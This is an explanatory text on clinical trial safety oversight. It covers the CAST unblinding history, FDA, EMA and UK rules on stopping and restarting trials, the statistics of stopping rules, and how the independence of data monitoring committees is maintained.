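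The results held up when the board met on 16 and 17 April. Patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had had 33 sudden cardiac deaths, compared with 9 among those assigned to the matching placebos. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 (7.7%) on the drugs and 22 (3.0%) on placebo. The board recommended ending treatment with both drugs and told the sponsor the same day. The final count of deaths and cardiac arrests was 63 on the drugs and 26 on placebo.

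Moricizine stayed in the trial because few patients had taken it and its early results were slightly favourable. Before the main comparison in the first trial, every patient briefly took an active drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. More patients than expected seemed to die in this period, but without a placebo group nobody could tell whether the drugs were responsible. In the second trial, the investigators therefore gave some patients a placebo for the first two weeks.

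In April 1991 the board, again using codes, saw 12 deaths in one group and 3 in the other during those two weeks. After its earlier experience, it unblinded itself at that meeting and found that all 12 deaths were in the moricizine group. It let the trial continue for three more months, then recommended stopping when the count reached 15 to 3. The coding caused no delay this time because the board was willing to unblind itself over a smaller difference than it had seen in 1988.

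### FDA policy on unblinding safety data

US safety reporting rules affect how often sponsors unblind data, because sponsors must report a serious and unexpected event only if there is evidence that the drug caused it. In its 2021 draft guidance, FDA explained that this evidence can come from a single case or from a comparison of groups, depending on the event.

Severe liver injury is rare and often caused by drugs, so one case can be enough to suggest that the drug was responsible. The agency advised sponsors to unblind that participant and to report the case only if the person had received an active drug. It did not expect occasional unblinding to damage a trial. But in a cohort of eight, with six on the drug and two on placebo, unblinding one person also reveals a little about the others. If that person received placebo, six of the other seven must be on the drug.

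A heart attack in a trial of older people is different, because some of them would have one anyway. The draft advised sponsors to compare the rates in treated and untreated people, using a process that protected the trial's blinding.

FDA (2025) issued the final guidance in December 2025, changing its advice on pooled analyses "to reduce the need for unblinding to evaluate safety data". Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*, reports that sponsors also have more freedom to choose who reviews the pooled data. The recommended analysis still includes comparisons between groups, alongside the rates expected in the population, according to *Final FDA Guidance Documents on Safety Reporting*, a summary by Prometrika, a company that provides services to sponsors. If a data monitoring committee does this work, its charter should include the task.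 Safety reporting is legally required, although the guidance itself is not binding.

A sponsor can limit unblinding by setting an expected rate in advance, watching the pooled total, and comparing the groups only if the total is too high. This works only if the expected rate is about right. CAST's planners first expected 425 sudden deaths, then lowered the figure to 300 because fewer patients on placebo were dying than they had predicted. If they had compared the pooled total with the original estimate, the extra deaths on encainide and flecainide could have gone unnoticed.

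## Stopping rules and how much harm they require

A committee that knows who took the drug must still decide how much harm justifies stopping. Stopping rules, set before the first dose, partly define that threshold. For trials in healthy volunteers, EMA expects the protocol to require that dosing stop at least when one participant has a serious adverse reaction or two participants in the same cohort have severe reactions that are not serious. The two severe reactions can be different, such as a severe headache in one person and severe vomiting in another.

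In the hypothetical asthma trial, dosing continued after the severe headache because it was the only severe reaction in its cohort. The irregular heartbeat was serious, so one case was enough to stop dosing.

The EMA also asks sponsors to consider stopping for moderate reactions, but doesn't specify how many should trigger a stop. It suggests continuously reviewing how many people have them, whether one person has several at once, and whether similar drugs have raised the same concern.

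### What each rule stops

An instruction to "stop" can mean five different things, and EMA expects the protocol to have a rule for each.

| What stops | What it would mean in the asthma trial |
|---|---|
| One person's dosing | A volunteer who reacts badly takes no more tablets |
| Dosing within a cohort | The sentinel reacts badly, so the other six receive nothing |
| Dose escalation | Nobody receives a higher dose |
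| The next part of the trial | Volunteers do not move from single to repeated doses |
| The whole trial | Nobody takes the drug again |

The same criterion can apply to several of these, but each rule must specify whether the stop is temporary or final. If a protocol forbids only escalation after a serious reaction, the clinic could keep giving the current dose to the rest of the cohort. The protocol in *Safety and immunogenicity of novel respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) vaccines* prevents this. Under its "halting rules for dose-escalation", nobody else receives the vaccine during a halt, and enrolment stops until the data monitoring committee has reviewed the events.

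The amount of harm required can also depend on whether the rule stops dosing for one person, dose escalation or the whole trial. *Who is a 'healthy subject'?* (Breithaupt-Groegler, Coch and colleagues, 2017) reports a consensus among German companies, academics, ethics committees and the national regulator. Under that consensus, one severe or serious event ends dosing for the person who has it. Escalation stops after one serious reaction, or when at least half the cohort has moderate or severe reactions. There is no numerical threshold for ending the whole trial, so the investigator and sponsor decide together.

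EMA's revised guideline, adopted later in 2017, is stricter about severe reactions, allowing only one. A threshold of half the cohort would be three of the six people on the drug, or four if the two people on placebo also count.

### Deciding whether the drug was responsible

EMA's two minimum rules count only events that are "at least possibly related" to the drug. This wording should cover many events, because almost any symptom that follows a dose could possibly be due to it. But relatedness is a judgement, and two careful doctors can disagree about the same headache. If the investigator is blinded, a reaction in someone who took the placebo can count too.

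Some protocols use narrower wording. The vaccine trial in *A phase 1, single-center, randomized, dose finding study to evaluate the safety* pauses when two people have severe events that are possibly related to the vaccine "with no other alternative or plausible causes". If two volunteers developed a high fever the day after vaccination, during a flu outbreak, both fevers would probably count under EMA's wording, but this protocol might exclude them both. The antibody trial in *Safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, and immunogenicity of an anti-SARS-CoV-2 monoclonal antibody HFB30132A* requires two severe events that are "related or probably related", although either the investigator or the sponsor can make that judgment.

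Breithaupt-Groegler and colleagues instead advise treating a serious event in a healthy volunteer, such as a heart attack or stroke, as drug-related unless another cause is clearly established. Under that standard, the appendicitis in the asthma trial might have stopped escalation, since doctors often can't say why a particular person gets appendicitis. The German group disagreed about when to end a person's dosing after a severe event, and some members would do so only if the drug had caused it.

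A protocol can also count adverse events regardless of cause. In *A phase I, randomized study to evaluate the safety, tolerability, and pharmacokinetics*, a trial of the experimental drug mefunidone, escalation would stop if more than a quarter of participants had severe events from any cause. The FDA's November 2026 draft guidance on early cancer trials applies a similar rule to trials that start with one patient per dose. The sponsor should switch to larger cohorts after any moderate or worse event, "regardless of attribution" but with some exception, according to The Priority Review's *FDA draft guidance sets out how early-phase solid tumor protocols should handle* (2026). A false alarm then adds only a few patients at a given dose, so the threshold can be low.

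The number of reactions needed to trigger a stopping rule matters as much as the rule's wording. *Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of NorUrsodeoxycholic Acid* describes a trial in healthy adults with a cautious standard for counting reactions, which included any that were not clearly due to something else. One serious reaction was enough to trigger the rule, but for severe reactions that were not serious, the limit was more than six of 14 people. If a drug caused such reactions in 30% of people, a cohort of 14 on the drug would exceed this limit only 9% of the time. EMA's limit of two or more would stop the same cohort 95% of the time.

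### Harm that a small cohort can miss

Even a strict rule has no effect until somebody has a reaction. Suppose a drug causes a certain reaction in one person in ten. Each person on the drug has a 90% chance of avoiding it, so the chance that all six people in a cohort avoid it is:

0.9⁶ = 0.53

More than half of such cohorts would have no reactions. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, and the chance that at least two of the six react, which would meet EMA's rule if the reactions were severe.

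| True rate of the reaction | Chance that none of six reacts | Chance that at least two react |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 3% |
| 10% | 53% | 11% |
| 20% | 26% | 34% |
| 30% | 12% | 58% |
| 50% | 2% | 89% |

A drug that causes severe reactions in one person in five would pass the two-reaction rule in about two thirds of cohorts. The rule for serious reactions already stops at a single case, so the sponsor can only make it more sensitive by adding people. A cohort would need 29 people on the same dose to have a 95% chance of showing at least one case of a reaction that affects one person in ten.

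The calculation also works backwards. If none of the six reacts, the highest rate that remains compatible with the result is the p that solves:

(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05

If none of the six participants in a cohort reacts at 10 mg, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the reaction rate is 39%. At any higher rate, a cohort with no reactions would occur less than 5% of the time. At that confidence level, the committee can rule out that the dose harms half the people who take it, but not that it harms a third.

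This does not make 39% a likely rate. ABPI's *Guidelines for Phase I clinical trials* (2018), from the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association, puts drug-related serious events in phase 1 trials at about 0.02%. Most of the confidence in a new dose comes from this record, the animal studies and the results at lower doses, and rather little comes from six uneventful days in a clinic.

### A Bayesian stopping rule

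A Bayesian rule combines earlier expectations with the trial's results. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each possible toxicity rate is before the trial, and updates the prior as results come in. Suppose the protocol stops dosing when:

P(toxicity rate > 20%, given the data) > 0.9

The simplest prior is uniform, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After x toxic events in n people, the updated distribution is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), a standard curve for an unknown proportion. The probability that the rate exceeds 20% is the area under the curve to the right of 20%. The last column uses a more optimistic prior, Beta(1, 9), with an average rate of 10%.

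| Toxic events among six people | Probability that the rate exceeds 20%, uniform prior | Same probability, optimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4 | More than 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 5 | More than 0.99 | 0.94 |

The trial stops after three events with the uniform prior and after five with the optimistic prior. A sponsor that is confident in its drug can therefore write a rule that almost never stops the trial, so the choice of prior deserves as much scrutiny as the 0.9 threshold.

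The uniform prior is not neutral either. It starts with an 80% probability that the toxicity rate exceeds 20%, which is far too high for most drugs in healthy volunteers. Two events in six people raise that probability only to 85%.

Even with this pessimistic start, the rule is lenient. If the true rate were 40%, six people would produce three or more events only 46% of the time. That might be acceptable for patients with advanced cancer, but not for healthy volunteers with nothing to gain. Lowering the tolerable rate from 20% to 5% makes the rule much stricter. With the uniform prior, one event in six people then gives a 0.96 probability that the true rate exceeds 5%, which is enough to stop dosing, as a single serious reaction is under EMA's rule.

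The 0.9 threshold also lets dosing continue until the drug is very probably too toxic. By contrast, the escalation method in ACUMEN, the melatonin trial in newborn babies, allows the next dose only if the chance that it is too high is at most 25%. With that limit, one event in six people would be too many in the uniform-prior column.

Bayesian rules become more useful as more people receive the same dose. With 12 people and the uniform prior, stopping takes at least four events, so the required proportion falls from a half to a third.

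### Boundaries in large trials

Monitoring committees in large trials compare the groups several times, which makes false alarms more likely. Statisticians control this by requiring stronger evidence at the early comparisons. They usually express the strength of the evidence as a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equally good.

The Haybittle-Peto boundary, from the 1970s, uses the same strict threshold at every early look, commonly 0.001. This uses up so little of the permitted error that the final analysis can keep a threshold of about 0.05. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary, published in 1979, starts far stricter and relaxes as data accumulate. These are the thresholds for five equally spaced looks:

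| Look | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 (final) | About 0.05 | 0.041 |

The choice of stopping boundary matters most early in a trial. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, chance alone would produce the first difference in deaths between the groups about once in 1,200 times. That difference would have crossed the Haybittle-Peto boundary but not the O'Brien-Fleming one.

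The original O'Brien-Fleming method requires the sponsor to fix the number and spacing of the looks in advance, but committees meet when their members are free and deaths do not arrive on schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced alpha spending to deal with this. Alpha is the total chance of a false positive that the trial allows, usually 5%. The protocol sets how much of it the committee may have spent when a fraction t of the expected data has arrived. A version that resembles O'Brien-Fleming is:

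alpha spent by t = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The committee may spend about 0.6% by the halfway point, 2.4% by three quarters and the full 5% by the end. It can add or move a look, and the formula gives the new threshold.

These methods do not work in a cohort of eight. The TGN1412 trial produced the most extreme split possible with six people on the drug and two on placebo, but the probability of that split arising by chance was 1 in 28, or 0.036, which would not have crossed a boundary of 0.001. Early trials therefore rely on counts and clinical judgement.

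### Why harm needs less evidence than benefit

Committees usually recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence than they would require to stop for benefit. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance on data monitoring committees describes this as the usual practice, according to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*.

Suppose a charter sets a threshold of 0.001 for benefit and 0.05 for harm, and 40 people have died in a trial with two equal groups. The committee could stop for benefit only if at least 31 of the deaths were on placebo, but it could stop for harm if at least 27 were on the drug.

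Stopping a trial for benefit requires stronger evidence than stopping for harm, partly because the drug may then go into general use, where a mistake could expose many patients to something useless. Stopping early for benefit also leaves less information on side effects, and it tends to exaggerate the benefit because trials stop when the results happen to look extreme. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, raises both problems and notes that rules for stopping early for benefit typically require highly persuasive results. A committee can stop a trial for harm once it concludes that continuing is no longer fair to the participants, even if it hasn't proved that the drug is dangerous.

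A very low threshold for harm can also stop a trial too early. It would have ended the atenolol trial, which went on to show a benefit. Harm can take many forms, and a committee that compares 20 unrelated kinds of adverse event at a threshold of 0.05 each should expect about one false alarm even from a harmless drug. A threshold for harm therefore works best for outcomes the committee named in advance, such as death. For other outcomes, the committee has to consider whether the finding makes biological sense.

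### Whether rules should bind or guide

Researchers disagree about whether a committee should have to follow a stopping rule once the results meet it. The E20 draft, which mainly concerns large confirmatory trials, generally favors giving committees some freedom. It describes a trial that plans to choose between two doses by comparing their benefits. If both work equally well but the higher dose has an unexpected safety problem, following the rule mechanically could mean choosing the worse dose.

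The draft takes the same view of futility rules, which stop a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit. With a nonbinding rule, the committee can continue after a futility signal without raising the chance of a false positive, because statisticians set the final threshold without assuming that the trial would stop. With a binding rule, they can relax the final threshold slightly, since some trials that would have produced a false positive will have ended early. If the committee then ignores the rule, the chance of a false positive rises above the planned level. Committees have less discretion with rules for declaring benefit, because stopping early without crossing the boundary removes its protection against false positives.

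The MRC Biostatistics Unit, a British research centre, objects that this preference allows "substantial divergences" between the plan and the trial. A sponsor could justify a design convincingly to regulators and then run a very different one. The unit wants the guideline to explain when departures are acceptable and sponsors to simulate the effects of likely departures on the trial, but it does not ask for every rule to be binding.

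The case for binding rules is stronger in first-in-human trials. Healthy volunteers gain nothing medically from another dose, so an unnecessary pause mostly just delays the sponsor and costs it money. Sponsor staff also often sit on the committee that would otherwise decide whether to stop. EMA accordingly requires "unambiguous" rules that stop dosing immediately. ABPI recommends flexible protocols, mainly so that sponsors can adjust doses and blood tests without an amendment, but it still requires stopping rules for individuals and cohorts. Breithaupt-Groegler and colleagues warn against applying one published set of escalation criteria as a fixed rule for every trial, but their warning concerns how the rules are written and doesn't justify ignoring them later.

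A binding rule can pause a trial without ending it. In *TRUE-1*, a Kenyan trial of a snakebite treatment, two severe reactions stop further dosing until the data monitoring committee has met, while the clinic continues to follow up everyone already treated. The pause is automatic, and the committee then judges whether to restart dosing. This seems the best arrangement for early trials, but it gives sponsors a reason to write lenient rules, so regulators need to check the thresholds before the trial starts.

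Binding rules should also leave the committee free to stop sooner. The protocol in *DON in pediatric cerebral malaria, a phase I/IIA dose-escalation safety study* halts escalation in adults if more than four of ten have moderate or severe drug-related events, or if anyone has a serious drug-related event. Escalation also stops if the safety monitors see an "overall pattern" of symptoms or laboratory results that they attribute to the drug, even if the count is below the limit.

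## Who has the power to stop a trial and to restart it

A stopping rule covers only the harms its writers anticipated. If several volunteers in the asthma trial began to have disturbing dreams, none of them severe, the protocol's rules might never apply, and someone would have to decide whether to stop the trial. The table summarises who could make that decision under American, European and British rules.

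| Who | What they can stop | Ground | Speed | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Their own treatment | None needed | At once | Nobody |
| Investigator | Dosing at their own site | Danger to participants | At once | In practice nobody at that site, but other sites can continue |
| Safety review committee | The next dose or cohort | A stopping rule, or the members' judgement | Usually at once | Nobody, if the protocol gives it the decision |
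| Data monitoring committee | Nothing directly | Accumulating results | When the sponsor acts | The sponsor |
| Sponsor | The whole trial | Any; it must stop if it finds an unreasonable and significant risk | At once; US limit of five working days after its decision | Nobody |
| Ethics committee | In the US, research it has approved | Unexpected serious harm, or a breach of its requirements | No notice period in the US rule | In Britain, sponsors can appeal against changes it requires |
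| Regulator | The trial, or part of it, in its own country | Mainly risk to participants | At once in an emergency, otherwise usually after hearing the sponsor | The sponsor can appeal, but in the US and Britain the order stands meanwhile |

### Participants and investigators

The main European law on drug trials, EU Regulation 536/2014, lets participants leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. The sponsor can keep using the data it collected before they left. A Council of the EU working document that compares the current law with proposed changes includes the right to leave.

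The EMA expects the sponsor to tell participants at every site about an emerging safety problem, such as a serious reaction, before the next planned dosing, so that they can decide whether to leave the trial. In the asthma trial, the sponsor would have to tell the volunteers still waiting for their 15 mg tablet that someone had fainted.

Investigators can stop dosing without asking anyone. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) normally forbids them to change the research without the ethics committee's approval, but it makes an exception for changes needed "to eliminate apparent immediate hazards". Article 54 of the EU regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2014), requires sponsors and investigators to take urgent safety measures if an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefits and risks. The sponsor then has seven days to notify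 the countries concerned.

British law also allows urgent safety measures. Since 28 April 2026, sponsors have had seven days instead of three to give written notice after taking such a measure, according to the Health Research Authority (HRA). DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* notes that they must still contact the MHRA within 24 hours.

The investigator's opinion can also determine whether others act. The British guidance *Clinical trials for medicines* tells sponsors not to downgrade an investigator's judgement that a drug may have caused an event. If the sponsor disagrees, the report should include both opinions. For example, a company doctor who blamed a participant's fainting on a missed breakfast could add that view but could not replace the investigator's. This guidance covers safety reporting, so the protocol still needs to state whose opinion counts towards a stopping rule.

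A sponsor cannot realistically make a doctor give a dose that the doctor considers unsafe, but it can continue the trial at other sites. *§ 312.56 Review of ongoing investigations*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), also requires the sponsor to either make an investigator who departs from the plan follow it or end that investigator's participation.

### The sponsor

The sponsor can end a trial for any reason, including lack of money. In the United States, a sponsor tests a drug under an investigational new drug application (IND), which can cover several trials. Under the eCFR, the sponsor can withdraw the IND at any time, which ends all the trials it covers.

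Under section 312.56, a sponsor that finds its drug poses "an unreasonable and significant risk" must stop the trials that present the risk as soon as possible, and at most five working days after deciding that they should end. It must also notify the FDA, the ethics committees and every investigator who has ever taken part in them.

The asthma clinic could give a whole cohort its first dose in less than five working days, so volunteers there depend more on the immediate stopping rules and on the investigator.

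Under Article 38 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation, a sponsor that halts a trial because the balance of benefits and risks has changed has up to 15 days to report it. The notice must give the reasons and describe the follow-up, which is important because a drug can cause harm after the last dose. British sponsors have 15 days to report that a trial has ended early, compared with 90 if it ended as planned. The MHRA reviews early endings and may ask for more information, according to its guidance on ending a trial in *Clinical trials for medicines*.

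### Binding and advisory committees

A safety review committee gets its authority mainly from the protocol, which Article 47 of the EU regulation requires the sponsor and investigator to follow. If the protocol leaves the dose decision to the committee, a sponsor would break the law by raising the dose after the committee refused, unless it changed the protocol first.

The committee's approval is less binding than its refusal. If it approves a 20 mg dose, the sponsor can still decide not to go ahead, and the investigator can decline to give the tablets.

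Giving the committee a binding vote protects participants from a sponsor that would otherwise ignore it, but not from one that dominates it. Such a vote would have made no difference at the contract research organisation that MHRA inspectors criticised for letting the sponsor drive the decisions.

By contrast, a data monitoring committee is independent but, for several reasons, can only make recommendations.

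An outside committee cannot end a trial by itself, mainly because the sponsor is legally responsible for the trial. The law requires the sponsor to monitor it, evaluate the safety evidence and report dangers. If the committee could end the trial alone, the sponsor would be answerable for a decision it had not made.

The sponsor may also know more about the drug than the committee does. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA notes that sponsors review adverse event reports from all trials of a product, whereas a committee may be monitoring only one. Two cases of irregular heartbeat in one trial might look like chance until four more appear in another. Data from other trials might instead show that the first two cases were a coincidence.

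Committees can also be wrong. The same guidance warns that a poorly constituted committee may miss problems, recommend unwarranted changes, or recommend changes without properly considering their consequences. A committee that made the final decisions would in effect be helping to run the trial, which could make it less willing to admit an earlier mistake.

These are good reasons to leave the sponsor in charge of a trial's design and future, but weaker reasons to let it continue dosing while it considers a warning. A charter or protocol could let the committee impose a short pause while leaving the permanent decision to the sponsor. The automatic pause in the Kenyan snakebite trial comes close to this.

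### If the sponsor rejects the advice

Suppose the asthma drug has reached a trial of 2,000 patients. The data monitoring committee finds more dangerous heart rhythms in the drug group and recommends stopping. The sponsor thinks the difference is due to chance and wants to wait for another 200 patients.

In the United States, the recommendation does not by itself oblige the sponsor to stop. The duty to stop under section 312.56 begins when the sponsor itself determines that the risk is unreasonable and significant, and the limit of five working days also runs from the sponsor's own decision. The sponsor must evaluate safety evidence as it arrives and can ask the FDA to discuss whether to stop, but the rule sets no deadline for reaching a conclusion. This seems a real weakness, because sponsors with a lot to lose from stopping have a strong reason to keep deliberating.

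Other bodies can step in if they know about the disagreement. The FDA's 2006 guidance confirms that an ethics committee may act on a data monitoring committee's recommendation to the sponsor. Investigators must make sure their ethics committees learn of significant new information, which may include such recommendations. The FDA can also order a halt.

News of the recommendation may have to pass through the sponsor. The guidance allows it to reach ethics committees directly, or through the sponsor or investigators. Investigators who have not seen the unblinded results may not learn of the dispute unless someone tells them. A charter can address this problem by requiring the sponsor to answer in writing within a few days, and to send any rejected safety recommendation to the regulator and ethics committees. ACUMEN, the melatonin trial in newborn babies, has a similar provision for disputes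 between its two committees.

The reverse disagreement is simpler. If the committee recommends continuing and the sponsor wants to stop, the trial stops.

### Ethics committees

FDA's *Mandatory IRB Reporting* sets out the US rule, 21 CFR 56.113. An ethics committee can suspend or terminate its approval if researchers are not following its requirements, or if the research "has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects". This wording does not require proof that the drug caused the harm. The committee must give its reasons and promptly inform the investigator, the institution and the FDA.

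If each hospital in a trial has its own ethics committee, one committee could suspend the research at its hospital while the other hospitals continued. The FDA would still learn of the suspension, and it can stop the whole trial.

In Britain, *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), in force since 28 April 2026, allows either the ethics committee or the MHRA to require changes to an approved trial to keep it safe or scientifically valid. The power to suspend the trial belongs to the MHRA, but an ethics committee could, for example, require a lower maximum dose. The committee must give at least seven days' notice and consider any objections, and the sponsor then has 28 days to give notice of an appeal.

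### Regulators

The FDA can stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold under section 312.42. For a phase 1 trial, the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, misleading information about the drug, and too little information to assess the risks. In phases 2 and 3, the agency can also impose a hold if the plan clearly cannot meet the trial's objectives. On its website, the FDA gives the further example of dosing all participants at the same time, as the TGN1412 trial nearly did, with a product that has a high potential for unpredictable acute reactions.

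Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA discusses the problem with the sponsor and tries to resolve it before imposing a clinical hold. It can impose the hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. A hold on a running trial stops recruitment, and patients already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA permits them to continue for their own safety. Stopping suddenly can harm someone whose disease the drug is controlling, a problem that rarely arises with healthy volunteers.

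The FDA can also terminate the whole IND. It normally has to propose termination first and give the sponsor 30 days to respond. But according to eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*, the agency must terminate the IND immediately if continuing the trial presents "an immediate and substantial danger". The sponsor then has an opportunity for a hearing on whether to reinstate it.

Each EU country acts on its own territory, so a trial suspended in one country could still be running in another. *Supervision by Member States, Union Inspections and Controls*, the chapter of the regulation that contains Article 77, allows a country to suspend a trial, revoke its authorisation or require changes if the country has justified grounds for believing that the trial no longer meets the law's requirements. It must first give the sponsor or investigator seven days to comment, unless it needs to act immediately.

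The British threshold for stopping a trial is lower than the American one. Under regulation 31 of the UK's trial rules, the MHRA needs only information "raising doubts about the safety or scientific validity of the trial". It normally gives a week's warning, but can act immediately if participants appear to be at imminent risk. The 2025 amendments also let it suspend part of a trial. In the asthma trial, for example, it could stop the 15 mg cohort while volunteers in a separate part of the trial continued on 5 mg.

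Sponsors can challenge these orders but cannot continue the trial while they do. In Britain they have 28 days to ask for a hearing before an expert committee. In the United States they can take a scientific dispute to the FDA's managers and suggest that the agency consult outside experts, but dosing cannot resume until the FDA lifts the hold.

### What it takes to restart

Any party with the power to stop a trial can do so alone. The trial can restart only if it has every approval the rules require and the sponsor, investigator and participants are all still willing.

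Under EMA's guideline, dosing can resume after a temporary stop without a substantial amendment if the review's conclusion falls "fully within predefined conditions" that the protocol sets for the stopping rule. Otherwise the sponsor needs an amendment, which EU and British law now call a substantial modification. In it, the sponsor must justify the proposed dose and the decision to continue, and describe any extra monitoring.

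Article 38 is stricter when a sponsor halts a trial because the balance of benefits and risks has changed, and treats every restart after such a halt as a substantial modification. The two texts are compatible if a pause that the protocol anticipated does not count as a halt of this kind. That reading seems reasonable when the review finds a harmless explanation, but not when it confirms a new danger.

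| Reason for the halt | What a restart needs | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary stopping rule, with its restart conditions met | The review that the protocol requires | Whatever the protocol specifies |
| EU: a halt unrelated to benefits or risks | A notice to the countries concerned | Up to 15 days after the restart |
| EU: a change in the balance of benefits and risks | Authorisation of a substantial modification | 43 days after validation of the application, or 74 if the authorities ask questions |
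| UK: a stop whose restart conditions are not met | Approval from the MHRA and the ethics committee | 7 days to validate the request and 35 to decide |
| UK: a suspension by the MHRA | Whatever conditions the notice sets | As the notice specifies |
| US: a clinical hold | A complete response from the sponsor and notification from the FDA | 30 days for the FDA to reply |

EU authorities can take another 50 days to consult experts on some advanced products. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act would cut the standard assessment from 38 days after validation to 28 days after submission. Britain already has a faster route for some modifications, in which the MHRA may rely on the sponsor's statement without assessing the change further. Sponsors can use this route only if they know of no new significant safety concern, which should exclude most restarts after an injury.

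Ethics committees can also block a restart under a revised plan. In the EU, a country must refuse a modification if an ethics committee has issued a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country. In the United States, an investigator can change the research without an ethics committee's approval only to remove a hazard, so an investigator who has stopped dosing can't use this exception to restart under a revised plan.

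A sponsor that submits a new IND can begin the trial after 30 days if the FDA has not objected. After a hold, the FDA also has 30 days to answer the sponsor's complete response, but the trial stays stopped if the FDA misses that deadline. If all trials under an IND remain on hold for a year, the FDA can make the IND inactive, and it can terminate the IND after five inactive years.

A simple calculation shows why it helps to let several parties stop a trial. Suppose five parties can each halt dosing, and each has a 40% chance of missing a real danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is:

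0.4⁵ = 0.01

Letting more parties stop a trial also produces more false alarms. If each of five parties independently has a 3% chance of stopping a safe trial, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. The benefit of having several parties is smaller than it would be if their mistakes were independent. If an event is missing from the investigator's records, the committee, the sponsor and the regulator can all miss it.

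In the asthma trial, dosing has stopped because one volunteer had a serious reaction and fainted. Suppose the protocol allows the trial to resume at 10 mg if the committee establishes that something other than the drug caused the fainting. If tests show that the volunteer has an inherited heart condition that fully explains it, the committee can restart the trial once it has recorded its conclusion. If the tests find nothing, the drug remains a possible cause and the sponsor needs an amendment. In Britain, getting one approved could take six weeks from submission, even if the authorities have no questions.

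That delay gives sponsors a reason to write broad restart conditions. If the asthma protocol had let the committee resume dosing whenever it considered this "appropriate", the sponsor's physician and two colleagues could have restarted the trial the next morning without asking anyone outside it. Regulators and ethics committees therefore need to examine the restart conditions as closely as the stopping rules when they first review the protocol.

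## How data monitoring committees are kept independent of sponsors

The company sponsoring a trial normally chooses the members of its data monitoring committee, defines their task and pays them. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA therefore described independence as a continuum and acknowledged that these committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor". Sponsors and regulators rely on several partial safeguards.

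Some safeguards keep the sponsor from influencing the committee, since a company that has spent years on a drug may find it hard to accept that the drug is harmful. Others keep the results from the sponsor. Suppose a better breathing test appears halfway through the asthma trial and the company wants to use it to measure whether the drug works. The company can switch tests without arousing suspicion if nobody there has seen any results, but the switch looks like an attempt to get a better result if someone there knows that the drug is doing badly on the old test. The FDA also noted in 2006 that blinding the sponsor may protect it from "securities issues". For example, an employee who knew that the trial was failing could sell shares before the public found out.

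### Screening for conflicts of interest

Screening keeps out people who stand to gain from a particular result. The FDA advises that members have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor, apart from their committee fees, and no other role in the trial. The trial's investigators should not be members, partly because an investigator who knew the early trend in the results might recruit different patients. The agency also warns of intellectual conflicts, since a doctor who has long argued that all drugs of the type being tested are dangerous may not judge the data fairly, even with no money at stake.

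Other cases are less clear. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, published in 2012, gives as examples people who own a few of the company's shares, belong to its speakers' bureau or work as investigators on another of its trials. Sponsors often exclude such people, but not always.

Strict screening can also exclude the people who know most about the disease, because companies have usually worked with them already. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes how four companies had this problem when they set up a joint committee for drug safety studies based on existing patient data. All four had long collaborated with many leading experts in endocrinology, so they struggled to find independent candidates. In hindsight, they could have asked a contractor or a professional society to find candidates for them. Their committee did not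 have to protect participants, but a drug trial in the same field would draw on the same experts.

Screening can also miss future relationships with the sponsor. If the rule bars only continuing ones, a member who hopes for consulting work after the trial has nothing to declare.

### Fees and legal protection

A sponsor that fixes the fee in advance cannot reward a convenient recommendation with more money. A fee per meeting still gives members a slight incentive to continue the trial. A member who earns $2,000 a meeting, with six meetings left, would lose $12,000 by recommending an immediate stop. A flat fee for the whole trial, payable even if it ends early, would remove that incentive, but members could still be influenced by the hope of being appointed to the sponsor's next committee.

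The four companies paid their committee through a contract research organisation, which put some distance between the members and each sponsor. But Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication, reports that many sponsors outsource committee reviews entirely to these organisations, which have a financial stake in the trial. For example, a contractor that also runs the asthma trial would lose work if the trial stopped after 800 patients.

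Members may also worry that a participant or investor will sue them. An indemnity is the sponsor's promise to cover their legal costs and any damages, so that they can recommend what they think is right instead of what would be easiest to defend in court. The protection depends on the wording, which the sponsor usually proposes. An indemnity that excludes negligence, for example, would not cover the kind of lawsuit members fear. An indemnity from a company with a single drug may also be worthless if the drug fails, unless insurance backs it.

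### The charter

Agreeing on a charter before there are any results makes it harder for the sponsor or the committee to change the rules to suit the data. In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA recommends that every member agree to the charter in writing before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first participant enrols. The charter should cover how the sponsor selects members and checks their conflicts of interest, who votes, how many members must attend, and who can see unblinded results. It should also state that the committee has no role in redesigning the trial after seeing those results.

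The sponsor often writes the first draft of the committee's charter, and members may not notice what is missing, such as a deadline for the sponsor to answer a safety recommendation. According to the FDA, charters have become longer and more detailed, which may make such gaps harder to spot.

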